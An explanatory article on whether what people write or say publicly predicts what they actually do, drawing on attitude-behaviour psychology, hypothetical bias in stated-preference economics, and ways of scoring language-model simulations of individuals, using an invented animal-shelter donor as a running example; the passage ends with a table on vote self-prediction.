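# Does what people write publicly predict the choices they actually make?

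## What it means to predict one person's choice

People often write in public about what they like, believe and plan to do, and others try to forecast their behaviour from it. Several fields have worked on the problem. Psychologists have measured attitudes with questionnaires since the 1920s, mostly on the assumption that attitudes guide behaviour. Economists have used surveys since the 1960s to value things that no market sells, such as a cleaner river. In the 2020s computer scientists began to give large language models (programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text) information about a real person and ask them to predict that person's answers. The difficulty in every case is that saying a thing and doing it are separate acts, and doing it is usually harder.

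Dana, an invented example, posts about her town's animal shelter three or four times a week. She shares photographs of dogs that need homes and argues with neighbours who complain about the barking. In March she posts that everyone in town ought to chip in. In April the shelter writes to ask her for $20 a month, and the choice to predict is whether she signs up.

### From an attitude to a choice

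Predicting Dana's choice from her posts alone depends on a series of steps. Dana first has an attitude, which is her favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a thing, a group or an action. She must then express it in public text, meaning anything she writes for an open or semi-open audience, such as posts, comments, profiles and reviews. A reader or a program infers from the text what sort of person wrote it, and uses that inference to predict her choice.

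Information can be lost at every link. Dana may post about the shelter because her friends do, and a neighbour who cares just as much may never post. A reader who sees the dogs in her posts may assume that she is kind and has money to spare, although no post mentions her money. Even a reader who is right about her attitude can be wrong about the donation. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021), a review of the psychological research, gives the example of two people who think equally well of their church, one of whom gives it money and the other time. Perhaps Dana already walks the dogs on Saturdays and feels she has done her share.

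Some forecasts skip most of the chain. A shelter that knows Dana gave $20 in each of the last three Decembers can make a decent guess about what she will give next December without considering how she feels about dogs.

### Opinions, intentions and actions

Dana thinks the shelter does good work, she plans to give it $20 a month, and she gave $20 on 3 May. These are three separate facts about her, and a method that predicts one may be useless for predicting the others. Her opinion is the broadest of the three. Ajzen and colleagues divide opinions like this into a general attitude toward an object (the shelter) and an attitude toward a behaviour (giving the shelter money), and the same person can feel positive about one and not the other.

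An intention is closer to the act. In *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, Conner and Norman (2022) distinguish a goal intention, such as getting fit, from a behavioural intention, such as exercising five times a week. "I want to help the shelter" is a goal intention, which Dana could satisfy in many ways, while "I will set up the payment tonight" is a behavioural intention because it specifies the act. She may still not do it, and psychologists call this shortfall the intention–behaviour gap.

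A forecast can fail in two ways. If Dana says she will give and then doesn't, she has contradicted herself, which Ajzen and colleagues call literal inconsistency. If she only said she loves the shelter, and a forecaster wrongly inferred that she would give, they call the mismatch evaluative inconsistency. Dana may not have been inconsistent at all in the second case, since the forecaster supplied the step from loving the shelter to giving.

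Psychologists try to close that gap with compatibility, the match between an attitude measure and a behaviour in action, target, context and time. In an example from Ajzen and colleagues about adult education, the action is enrolling, the target is a course, the context is the local college that teaches it, and the time is the next time the course runs. A compatible question specifies all four. "I love the shelter" specifies only the target, whereas "How do you feel about starting a $20 monthly payment to the shelter online this month?" specifies all four. A compatible question can also be broad. If the shelter wants to know who will support it in any form over the next year, a broad question works well, provided the shelter then counts gifts, hours and adoptions together.

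Economists draw a different distinction, between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want or would choose when the answer has no consequences. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions describes the usual tool, a questionnaire about what people would pay for some outcome. A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices imply that they want, and Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, place such choices in real markets. But a choice is evidence about preferences only among the options that the person had and knew of. If the shelter's letter went to Dana's spam folder, her failure to pay is not evidence about what she wants.

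Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or do and what they pay or do when the choice is real. If 40 people in 100 tick "yes, I would give $20" but only 10 give once the form asks for a card number, the bias is 30 percentage points. Measuring it requires a benchmark for real choices, and Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, find that researchers have not agreed on one. Some compare survey answers with behaviour outside any study. Others use an incentivised choice, made within a study, that changes what the participant is paid. In a common version, participants answer a series of questions knowing that the researchers will pick one at random and carry out the answer. The money is real, but it often comes from a sum the researchers gave participants at the start, and spending that may not feel like spending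 one's wages.

### Knowing the group and knowing the person

Suppose the shelter writes to 1,000 supporters. The treasurer wants to know how much money will come in, and the fundraiser wants to know whom to call. A forecast that 100 people will give can provide the treasurer with exactly the right number of donors and still be useless to the fundraiser if it names the wrong people.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) sets out three standards for predictions. They can match the average answer to each question, the spread of high and low answers around that average, or each person's own departure from it. Shuffling the predictions for each question among the people separates the third standard from the first two. The average and the spread stay the same, but each person now has a prediction made for someone else, so any information about how that person differs from the average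 is lost.

A model can also rank supporters correctly while getting the total wrong. If it predicts $10 too much for every supporter, its total is badly off, but the shelter can still use it to make an excellent list of whom to telephone. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that a small sample of real answers is enough to correct a shared error like this. The correction can't add information about individuals that the predictions lacked. They extend the argument to experiments. If the shelter tests a letter with a photograph against one without, a model may correctly predict that the photograph raises the average gift without being able to predict which of the people who received it gave more than the rest.

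Good guesses about individuals can also produce a bad forecast for the group simply because of how they add up. If each of the 1,000 supporters has a 10% chance of giving, the best guess for each one is "no". Those guesses add up to zero donors, but about 100 supporters will give.

A pollster can use predictions that are accurate only for a group, but an individual simulation has to be accurate about one person. It is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular real person, and papers also call it a digital twin or a generative agent. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) shows the usual procedure. Researchers collect interviews and survey answers from a person, put them into the model's prompt with an instruction to imitate that person, hold back the person's answer to the question being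 tested, and compare the model's answer with it. Accuracy about the individual matters even more for a personal agent, an AI system that makes or carries out decisions for a particular person. For example, an agent that handles Dana's giving has to predict what Dana would choose, even when her choice differs from the average supporter's.

Ahn and colleagues distinguish two ways a person can differ from others. Some people give higher answers than others to nearly every question, and a general description of a person may capture that. Other differences are specific to one question. For example, a person may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. Whether Dana pays the shelter $20 could well depend on a difference of the second kind, and if so, knowing that she is generous in general would help only a little in predicting it.

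### How to score a prediction

Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, is the most natural score, but it is easy to misread. If 90 of 100 people never donate, the rule "nobody donates" is 90% accurate but identifies no donors. A model that flags 20 people as likely donors and catches 8 of the 10 real ones is only 86% accurate, because it is wrong about 12 people who don't give and 2 who do. A fundraiser with time for only 20 phone calls would still much prefer the model.

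The empty rule is an example of a baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone. When answers are numbers, the usual equivalent predicts the average for everyone. Neither baseline uses any information about the individual, so a model meant to predict individual choices should beat both.

At the other end of the scale, even a very good model will miss some answers, because people do not always agree with themselves. Retest consistency is how closely people reproduce their own answers when asked again, usually two weeks later. Suppose that it is 80% for some survey, that a model matches people's answers 70% of the time, and that the commonest-answer guess matches 60%. Researchers often divide the model's score by the retest figure, and 70/80 puts the model at 87.5% of the ceiling. That sounds close to finished. But the commonest-answer guess, on the same arithmetic, already reaches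 60/80, or 75%. The alternative is to ask how much of the distance between the guess and the ceiling the model covers:

$$\frac{70-60}{80-60}=\frac{1}{2}$$

"87.5% of the ceiling" and "half of the gap" describe the same model. The second figure is more informative about individuals, but it depends on the baseline. For example, Park and colleagues measure some of their gaps from a simulation given only a person's demographics.

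Retest consistency is a sensible yardstick for a model's accuracy, but it isn't strictly a ceiling, because a model could in principle exceed it. Suppose a woman answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time.

Predictions of amounts and ratings get credit for being close. The standard score is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between each prediction and the true value, whether the prediction is too high or too low, so a lower score is better. If three people give $0, $10 and $50 and the predictions were $10, $10 and $30, the errors are $10, $0 and $20, and the mean absolute error is $10.

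*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) turns this error into an accuracy score by dividing it by the width of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, which is 6 points wide, predicting 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. A guess can score high on this measure without using any information about the person. If people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 for everybody scores 0.75 on average.

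Correlation is meant to capture what these measures miss. It runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. There are two ways to compute it from the same data, and they measure different things. In the invented table below, three people answer four questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model predicts that everyone will give the average answer to each question.

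| Question | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Model's answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shelter does useful work | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| I would adopt a rescue animal | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| I would give $20 a month | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| I would volunteer at weekends | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Down the columns, the correlation between the model's four answers and the person's own is 0.98 for Ana, 0.89 for Ben and 0.96 for Cleo. The mean absolute error is two thirds of a point, which is 89% on the accuracy score of Peng and colleagues. These results come entirely from the fact that most people would sooner praise a shelter than pay for it, so they don't show that the model knows these three people well.

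In the row about the $20, Ana is the most likely to give and Ben the least, but the model predicts 2 for all three people. The across-person correlation measures how well the predictions for one question rank people from low to high, and identical predictions don't rank them at all. Strictly speaking, the correlation is undefined here, because its formula divides by the variation in the predictions, which is zero. Peng and colleagues record the correlation as zero in such cases.

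Personality psychologists had the same problem when studying how well one person can judge another. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* uses the term trait accuracy for judging which people are more agreeable than others, and profile accuracy for judging whether one person is more agreeable than extraverted. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* starts from the observation that most people resemble the average, so a judge can score well on profile accuracy by describing the typical person. One remedy, used by Ahn and colleagues, is to subtract the average answer to each question from both the real answers and the predictions before comparing them. In the table, this leaves Ana at +1 on the $20 question, Ben at −1, and the model at zero for everyone.

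A model can also rank people correctly but predict the wrong values for them. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. One model predicts 3 for both, and another predicts 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point on average, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. That helps a fundraiser decide whom to call first, but it may not help a personal agent set the size of Dana's monthly payment, because the amount would still be wrong.

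## When attitudes lead to matching actions

Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether attitudes predict behaviour at all. The best-known evidence that they don't comes from the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere. *Attitudes vs. Actions* (Fetter-Vorm, 2017) recounts how he toured the United States with two Chinese students in 1931. Prejudice against Asians was common, and LaPiere expected hotels and restaurants to turn the students away often, but only one of the 251 places they visited did. Six months later he wrote to all 251 to ask whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 answered no, although they could also have answered "depends upon the circumstances", according to PsyBlog's *Why People Say One Thing But Do Another*. At least 117 places therefore said they would refuse the kind of guest they had already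 served.

LaPiere's 1934 study has serious flaws as evidence about attitudes. Ajzen and colleagues report Dillehay's 1973 objection that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the guests. A desk clerk could have given a room to guests the owner would have refused. The letter was also about a whole category of people, whereas the clerk was looking at two students travelling with a professor. Because almost every place served them, the study can't show whether the more hostile owners were more likely to refuse.

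Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that later readers misunderstood LaPiere. On their reading, a true attitude is a tendency to act in a certain way, and LaPiere showed how badly a questionnaire can measure it.

Corey's 1937 study of cheating had a better design because it measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. Corey measured college students' attitudes toward cheating at the start of a semester and then let them score their own tests. The correlation between attitude and cheating was close to zero.

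By the late 1960s researchers had published at least 45 studies of this kind, and in 1969 Wicker reviewed the evidence. Wicker wrote that the correlations were "rarely above .30" and often "near zero". If half of a town likes the animal shelter and half of the town gives it money, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that 65% of the people who like the shelter give, compared with 35% of the rest. Wicker also doubted that people have stable attitudes that shape both what they say and what they do.

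Some psychologists suspected that people were hiding their real attitudes. Researchers had already tried disguised questions and bodily measures such as heart rate and sweating, but in the few studies that compared them, direct questions predicted behaviour better. The idea came back in the 1990s with tests of implicit attitudes, which rely on reaction times. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025) pools the results of 1,108 studies of both kinds of attitude. Each kind had a small effect on behaviour independent of the other, and the attitudes people openly reported had the larger effect. Uncovering hidden attitudes would therefore improve predictions somewhat, but not nearly enough to answer Wicker.

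### Why one act is a poor test

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein had a different explanation. Researchers had usually measured a broad attitude and then picked a single act that was easy to observe. Himelstein and Moore, for example, used white participants' attitudes toward African Americans to predict whether they would sign a petition for longer library hours after watching a black or a white person sign it or refuse. The participants' views on library hours presumably mattered too.

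Any single act has many causes besides a person's attitude, and most of them are unrelated to the causes of that person's other acts. Someone who loves an animal shelter may never walk its dogs because she is allergic to them, and may never adopt one because her landlord forbids pets. If a researcher adds up many different acts, these other causes tend to cancel out, while the attitude influences every act in the same direction.

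The arithmetic is simple enough to work through. Take ten ways to help the shelter over a year, such as giving money, walking dogs, adopting, driving animals to the vet and bringing old blankets. Put each act on a scale with a variance of 1, and suppose that each correlates 0.30 with people's general attitude to the shelter. If the attitude is the only cause that the acts share, any two of them correlate 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.09. The correlation between the attitude and the sum of all ten acts is then

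$$\frac{10\times 0.30}{\sqrt{10+90\times 0.09}}=\frac{3}{4.25}\approx 0.71$$

The numerator is the sum of the attitude's correlations with the ten acts. The expression under the square root is the variance of the total, which consists of a variance of 1 for each act plus 90 terms for the correlations between each act and the nine others. An attitude that predicts each act weakly therefore predicts the total well. The gain is smaller if the acts share other causes. For example, if people with free time do more of everything, and this raises the correlation between acts to 0.20, the attitude's correlation with the total falls to 0.57.

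Real data show much the same pattern. In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people which of 100 religious acts they performed. General attitudes toward religion mostly predicted single acts poorly, but they correlated between 0.61 and 0.71 with the total number of acts performed. Sivacek and Crano studied students whose university might require them to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. The students could sign a petition against the exam, volunteer to help the campaign and pledge hours of work. Their attitudes to the exam correlated between 0.34 and 0.43 with the separate acts and 0.60 with a scale combining all three. The formula above gives 0.59 for three acts with correlations in the middle of that range.

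General attitudes predict behavior when many acts are added up, but this doesn't help a shelter predict who will sign up to give $20 a month, because signing up is a single act.

### Asking about the act itself

To predict a single act, Ajzen and Fishbein advised measuring an attitude that matches the behaviour in action, target, context and time. The best evidence for this comes from studies that changed the question and held everything else constant. Ajzen and colleagues single out eight such experiments from Kraus's (1995) meta-analysis, *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*. In these, attitudes toward the behaviour correlated 0.54 with the behaviour, while general attitudes toward its target correlated only 0.13. In the town where half the people give, a correlation of 0.54 means that 77% of people with favourable attitudes give, compared with 23% of the others. With a correlation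 of 0.13, the figures are 56.5% and 43.5%.

Attitudes have also predicted behavior in studies outside the laboratory. Manstead, Proffitt and Smart asked pregnant women how they felt about breastfeeding compared with bottle-feeding, and their answers correlated 0.67 with how they fed their babies in the first six weeks. The form of the answer also affects how well it predicts behavior. Courneya and McAuley asked people in two ways about their plans to exercise over the next four weeks. The number of times people intended to exercise correlated 0.60 with the number of times they later reported exercising, while a rating of how likely they were to exercise correlated 0.44.

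The drawback of compatibility is that the forecaster has to know in advance which act matters and ask each person about it. That question is close to "Will you do it?", and people's forecasts of their own behaviour also have problems when nothing is at stake.

### The theory of planned behaviour

A compatible attitude still leaves a lot unexplained. Dana may think that paying the shelter $20 a month is an excellent idea but that she can't afford it. Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which grew out of earlier work with Fishbein, covers such cases by adding other causes. In this theory, the immediate cause of an act is the intention to perform it, and three things shape that intention. The table lists them with the range of average correlations that Ajzen and colleagues collect from several meta-analyses.

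| Component | What Dana might think | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude toward the act | Paying $20 a month would do some good | 0.45 to 0.60 |
| Subjective norm | My friends would expect me to | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| Perceived behavioural control | I can afford it and know how to set it up | 0.35 to 0.46 |

Attitudes rest on beliefs about what the act will lead to, norms on beliefs about who will approve, and perceived control on beliefs about what might get in the way. The three overlap, so their contributions don't simply add up. When researchers measured all three together, perceived control explained on average 6% of the variance in intentions beyond what attitudes and norms explained.

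Someone who intends to pay but has no bank account won't pay. In Ajzen's original version of the theory, which *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* sets out, a person's control over a behaviour therefore also determines how far their intentions lead to it. In practice, most researchers have simply added perceived control as another predictor. On average it explains about 2% more of the variance in behaviour, but it added 1% for people attending an exercise class and 12% for smokers trying not to smoke.

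Armitage and Conner pooled 185 studies of the whole theory in 2001. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Theory of planned behavior*, they found that the theory accounted for 39% of the variation in intentions and 27% of the variation in behaviour. For behaviour, the figure was 31% when people reported their own and 21% when researchers observed it or used other objective measures. People who want to look consistent can change what they report more easily than what they do, and this problem affects much of the literature.

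Intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes do, but they predict inaction more reliably than action. People who don't intend to use condoms, go for cancer screening or exercise rarely do so, but among those who do intend to, between 26% and 57% don't follow through. Intentions can also change before it is time to act. Sheeran, Orbell and Trafimow asked students twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intention correlated 0.58 with the studying they later reported among students whose answers stayed much the same, but 0.08 among those whose answers changed more.

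These correlations can't show whether intentions cause behaviour, because people who intend to exercise may simply be people who already exercise. Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore reviewed 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions, to see whether behaviour changed too. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of untreated people, but outdid only about 64% of them in behaviour. So intentions do affect behaviour, but behaviour changes considerably less than intentions do.

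### How strong the link is, and when

The average correlation between attitudes and behaviour ranges from 0.30 to 0.51 in three reviews, depending on which studies they include. Kraus found 0.38 across 88 studies. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) found 0.51 across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. The most recent review, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), combined six meta-analyses of studies that measured attitudes first and behaviour later. On average, behaviour correlated 0.30 with attitudes across 426 studies and 0.42 with intentions across 465.

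The figure of 0.51 is high because of the kind of studies Glasman and Albarracín included. They wanted to know how the way an attitude forms affects its later influence, so they kept only studies in which people met something new to them, such as an unfamiliar puzzle, product or university policy. Participants learned about it, gave their opinion and then had a chance to act, often in the same session. This has the advantage of ruling out old habits as an explanation, but it also removes much of what keeps people from acting on their opinions in ordinary life.

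Conner and Norman also calculated how well attitudes and intentions predict behaviour once past behaviour is taken into account, which is closer to the problem of forecasting a person who already has a history. The figure for attitudes dropped from 0.30 to 0.14, and the one for intentions from 0.42 to 0.22. When they also accounted for intentions, the figure for attitudes fell to 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits Ajzen's theory, in which attitudes affect behaviour through intentions.

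Research on exercise gives similar results. In *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) pooled 92 studies with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between the intention to exercise and exercising. In *Behavior plan and the intention–behavior gap in physical activity* (2026), a meta-analysis of adolescents and college students, attitudes correlated 0.28 with self-reported exercise and 0.125 with objectively measured exercise. Only two studies had objective measures, so the second figure is uncertain, but the drop is consistent with Armitage and Conner's results.

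These averages cover very different cases. Before their own analysis, Glasman and Albarracín noted that correlations between attitudes and actions in the literature ranged from −0.20 to 0.73. They found that attitudes predict actions better when they are easy to recall and stable over time, and that several other conditions matter because they affect recall or stability. People recall an attitude more easily if they have direct experience with its subject and if they have expressed it often. Attitudes are more stable when people feel confident about them, when they are based on information relevant to the action, and when that information is one-sided.

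In a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio, attitudes predicted behavior better when they came from direct experience. Some participants worked on five types of puzzle, while others only read descriptions and saw solved examples. All of them rated how interesting the puzzles were and then had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. For those who had worked on the puzzles, the ratings correlated 0.51 and 0.54 with two measures of what they chose to play with, compared with 0.22 and 0.20 for the others. Doll and Ajzen later ran a similar comparison with video games and found that experience made attitudes easier to recall and more stable. The stability explained the better predictions more fully than ease of recall did.

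Attitudes also predict actions better when people have something at stake. In Sivacek and Crano's study of the exam, attitudes correlated 0.82 with the combined measure of protest among the third of students whom the exam would affect most, and 0.53 among the third whom it would affect least. Conner and Norman also report that how pleasant people find an act correlates 0.30 with doing it, compared with 0.19 for how useful or healthy they think it is. This suggests that "I love walking these dogs" is a better sign that someone will act than "the shelter deserves support".

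### Hard acts and easy acts

Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that many people whose words and actions seem to conflict are being consistent. Words and actions can both express the same disposition, but one is usually harder than the other. A person may therefore manage only the easier one, just as a high jumper may clear 1.5 metres but fail at 2 metres.

Campbell applied this to LaPiere. Turning a couple away to their faces is awkward, and writing "no" to a stranger's letter is easy. If all that differs between owners is how prejudiced they are, there should be three types:

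| Owner's prejudice | Refuses by letter (easy) | Refuses in person (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Moderate | Yes | No |
| Strong | Yes | Yes |

An owner who welcomed Chinese guests by letter but turned them away at the door would count against Campbell's theory. The table does not include this pattern, and at most one place could have shown it, because only one turned the travellers away. LaPiere's results therefore fit the theory, but they had almost no chance of contradicting it. On Campbell's account, 117 or 118 of the 128 places that replied had moderately prejudiced owners, but nobody measured their prejudice separately. Dillehay's objection applies here too, because the theory concerns one person's disposition, and different people may have written the letter and welcomed the travellers.

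A fairer test measures the disposition separately. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal did this in 2004 with contributions to a scholarship fund. Some participants agreed to contribute when the question was hypothetical and then declined when the money was real. Their attitudes toward contributing were as favourable as those of the people who agreed both times. If Campbell is right, they should have been lukewarm. Sheeran found much the same in data on exercise.

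The psychologist Florian Kaiser has rebuilt Campbell's idea into a method of measurement. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, treat every act as a trade-off between the person's attitude and the costs of the act, which may be money, time, effort or other people's disapproval. Researchers can then infer how strong an attitude is from the costs that a person is willing to bear. They replace Campbell's strict ordering, in which anyone who does a hard thing must also do every easier one, with a model named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch that deals in probabilities:

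$$P(\text{act})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{attitude}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

When attitude and difficulty are equal, the chance of acting is 50%. Suppose Dana's attitude to the shelter is 2 and her neighbour's is 0, while liking one of the shelter's posts has a difficulty of −2 and paying $20 a month has a difficulty of 3. Dana then has a 98% chance of liking the post and a 27% chance of paying, compared with 88% and 5% for her neighbour. Dana will probably like the post and not pay, which is not inconsistent. But she is more than five times as likely to pay as her neighbour, a difference that can't be seen from their similar chances of liking the post.

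One objection is that the argument is circular, because it infers attitudes from acts and then uses the attitudes to explain the acts. Campbell himself worried about this. Kaiser and Wilson answer that it is circular only if the same acts are used for both steps, so they measure the attitude with one set of responses and predict a different set. This answer is logically sound, but when the first set consists of past acts, as in much of Kaiser's work on the environment, a successful prediction may mostly show that people keep doing what they did before.

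Their own demonstration avoids that problem by using opinions. In a survey of 2,257 people around the 1984 US presidential election, they built their measure from 44 reactions to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Knowing people's scores on this measure raised the chance of correctly identifying which of the two they voted for from 58% to about 88%. That is an impressive result for a single act, although the votes were self-reported. It is weak evidence about difficulty, however, because ticking one name is about as hard as ticking the other. It does suggest that general attitudes can predict a single choice very well when the options are about equally difficult and people are choosing directly between the things they have attitudes about.

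Choosing whether to give money is different because one option is to do nothing. Wallace and colleagues pooled 466 results in 2005 and found that attitudes predict behaviour less well when the behaviour is difficult and when people are under social pressure to engage in it. Overall, the evidence supports about half of Campbell's argument. Difficulty explains why far more people praise a shelter than donate to it, but the scholarship experiment shows that it doesn't explain which of two equally enthusiastic people will donate.

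### What a post leaves out

Most of Dana's posts, like "I love the shelter", specify only a target. Even "everyone in town ought to chip in" is about what people in general should do, and it leaves open how much, when, and whether Dana includes herself.

*The persuasive impact of attitudinal, behavioral, and combined message statements* (Zhou and Albarracín, 2026) sorts short statements in the style of social media into those that express an attitude ("The car was good"), those that describe a behaviour ("I bought the car") and those that do both ("I liked buying the car"). In the first experiment, readers' own attitudes to a product differed by 1.77 points on a five-point scale depending on whether an invented user had called it good or bad, and by 0.92 points depending on whether the user reported buying it. Someone trying to predict what the writer of a post will do, however, should probably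 give more weight to a reported purchase than to praise, since the purchase is at least the kind of act being predicted.

General posts should predict how much someone does overall. If Dana posts warmly about the shelter all year, she will probably do more for it in total than an indifferent neighbour, but it is much harder to say whether she will accept one particular request. Collecting more of her posts won't help much. A thousand posts may measure her general attitude almost perfectly, but that attitude is only weakly linked to any single act. Kraus's correlation of 0.13 came from imperfect questionnaires. If only 70% of the variance in their scores was real and the rest was noise, a perfect measure of the same attitude would raise the correlation to about 0.16.

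Dana has some of the features that strengthen the link. She expresses her attitude several times a week, and if she walks the dogs, she has direct experience. But her neighbours can see her posts, while she would fill in the payment form alone. Glasman and Albarracín argue that attitudes people report in public may not carry over to what they do in private. They cite earlier work in which attitudes predicted behaviour better when people did not expect to discuss them with others.

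The age of a post matters too. In research on condom use, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.60 after one month and 0.12 after a year, so the shelter may learn very little now from a plan Dana posted last spring.

The most useful post for predicting a donation would be something like "I'm setting up $20 a month for the shelter on Friday", which names the action, the target and the time. Writing it could also make the payment more likely. Across 94 samples, getting people to specify when, where and how they would act had a medium-to-large effect on whether they reached their goals. Ajzen and colleagues suggest that part of this effect may come from the sense of commitment such a statement creates. In one study, people who explicitly committed to returning a short survey did so about as reliably as those who had also planned when and where to do it.

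## What people say they would do when nothing is at stake

Some of the enthusiasm in Dana's posts may be meant to impress her readers. Suppose the shelter sends her an anonymous survey that asks, "Would you give us $20 a month?" Her neighbours won't see the answer, and ticking "yes" costs her nothing. If she ticks "yes" and then ignores the real request, she can't have been showing off to her neighbours. Studies of private answers therefore give a rough idea of how far words and actions differ because of cost alone. They rarely remove the audience completely, since many researchers ask their questions by telephone or in a classroom, where the person asking is a small audience.

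### Naming a price and paying it

Economists often express hypothetical bias as a ratio. If people say they would pay $15 on average for an electric juicer, and similar people who can really buy one pay $10 on average, the ratio is 1.5. To measure what people will really pay, some experimenters hold an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the juicer is worth to you gains you nothing and may lose you the juicer. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020) lists this auction among several methods that make people's answers binding.

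*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pools 29 experimental studies, in which people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 results from 28 studies. The mean ratio of stated to actual value was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. The ten largest ratios, which average 10.3, pull up the mean, and the other 73 average 1.54. Murphy and colleagues looked for something the extreme results had in common and didn't find it, so a forecaster can't easily tell in advance how far off a survey will be.

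The reviews also disagree because they include different studies. Murphy and colleagues left out any study that used one method for the hypothetical price and another for the real one, since the change of method could produce a gap on its own. They also left out studies of how much money people would demand to give something up. List and Gallet had found more bias in those studies, but they had only eight such results. Two of the eight came from a single study that had changed methods, and their ratios were at least 17 times the average of the others. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a later and much larger analysis, covers 462 results from 87 studies and estimates the overstatement at a factor of two.

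The bias grows with the sum. Murphy and colleagues fitted an equation to their data that predicts the real payment from the stated one:

$$\ln(\text{paid})=0.199+0.498\,\ln(\text{stated})+0.046\,(\ln(\text{stated}))^2$$

The equation predicts that people who say they would pay $5 will actually pay about $3, while a stated $20 becomes about $8 and a stated $100 about $32. The ratio of stated to actual payment therefore rises from 1.6 to 3.1. The article's text gives a ratio of about one for a stated $10, but the equation gives two. The equation fits well, partly because the stated values range from 8 cents to $301, and almost any survey would show that people will pay more for the most expensive of these things than for the cheapest.

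We can't infer much about Dana from any of this, because the equation reduces everyone's $20 to the same $8. Dana also faces a yes-or-no choice, and Murphy and colleagues had to exclude 13 studies that reported only how many people said yes. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* notes that in such studies, too, more people say yes hypothetically than when they have to pay.

To learn about individuals, researchers have to ask the same people both the hypothetical question and the real one. This also rules out differences between two groups of people as the reason their answers differ. But someone who has just promised $20 may pay it to look consistent. Murphy and colleagues suggest that this is why studies that questioned the same people twice found less bias.

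Some remedies seem to reduce the bias, such as reminding people of their budgets, warning them that people tend to exaggerate, or discounting the answers of those who were unsure. Across nine studies that reported results with and without this kind of correction, the median ratio was 2.66 without it and 1.18 with it. Bias isn't universal, either. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) discusses recent studies in which some outcomes did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical stakes. But a difference may exist even if it is not statistically significant, especially in a small sample.

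### Forecasting one's own behaviour

Asking people what they would pay for something is a way of asking what it is worth to them. When they are asked to predict what they will do, they can answer more candidly, for example by saying "I'd like to give, but I know what I'm like." People don't seem to make much use of this chance to be candid.

*Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) starts from the finding that people typically think they are more likely than their peers to do kind and generous things. They can't all be right, but they could be overestimating themselves or underestimating everyone else. To find out which, a researcher has to compare what people predict about themselves and about their peers with what people actually do. In an invented example, 70 out of 100 students say they will buy a charity raffle ticket, the students predict that 45 out of 100 classmates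 will, and 40 do. The students have overestimated themselves by 30 percentage points and their classmates by only 5.

Real people show the same pattern, according to researchers writing in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. They had asked people whether they would donate to charity, cooperate with a partner in an experiment or vote in a coming election, and whether their peers would. People consistently said they were much more likely than their peers to do the right thing, but they predicted their peers' behavior more accurately than their own.

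Dana's guess about how many of her neighbours would pay $20 a month may therefore be a better estimate of her own chance of paying than her forecast about herself. But it would correct only her optimism, because it is a guess about a typical neighbour.

Voting is a good test of how well people predict their own actions because officials record who votes. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) matched telephone surveys from three American elections to these records. The table shows turnout among respondents who were surest they would vote and among those who said they would not.

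| Election | Voted after saying they would | Voted after saying they would not |
|---|---|---|
| 2008, presidential | 87% | 55% |
| 2009, New Jersey | 46% | 29% |
| 2011, Wisconsin recall | 83% | 40% |

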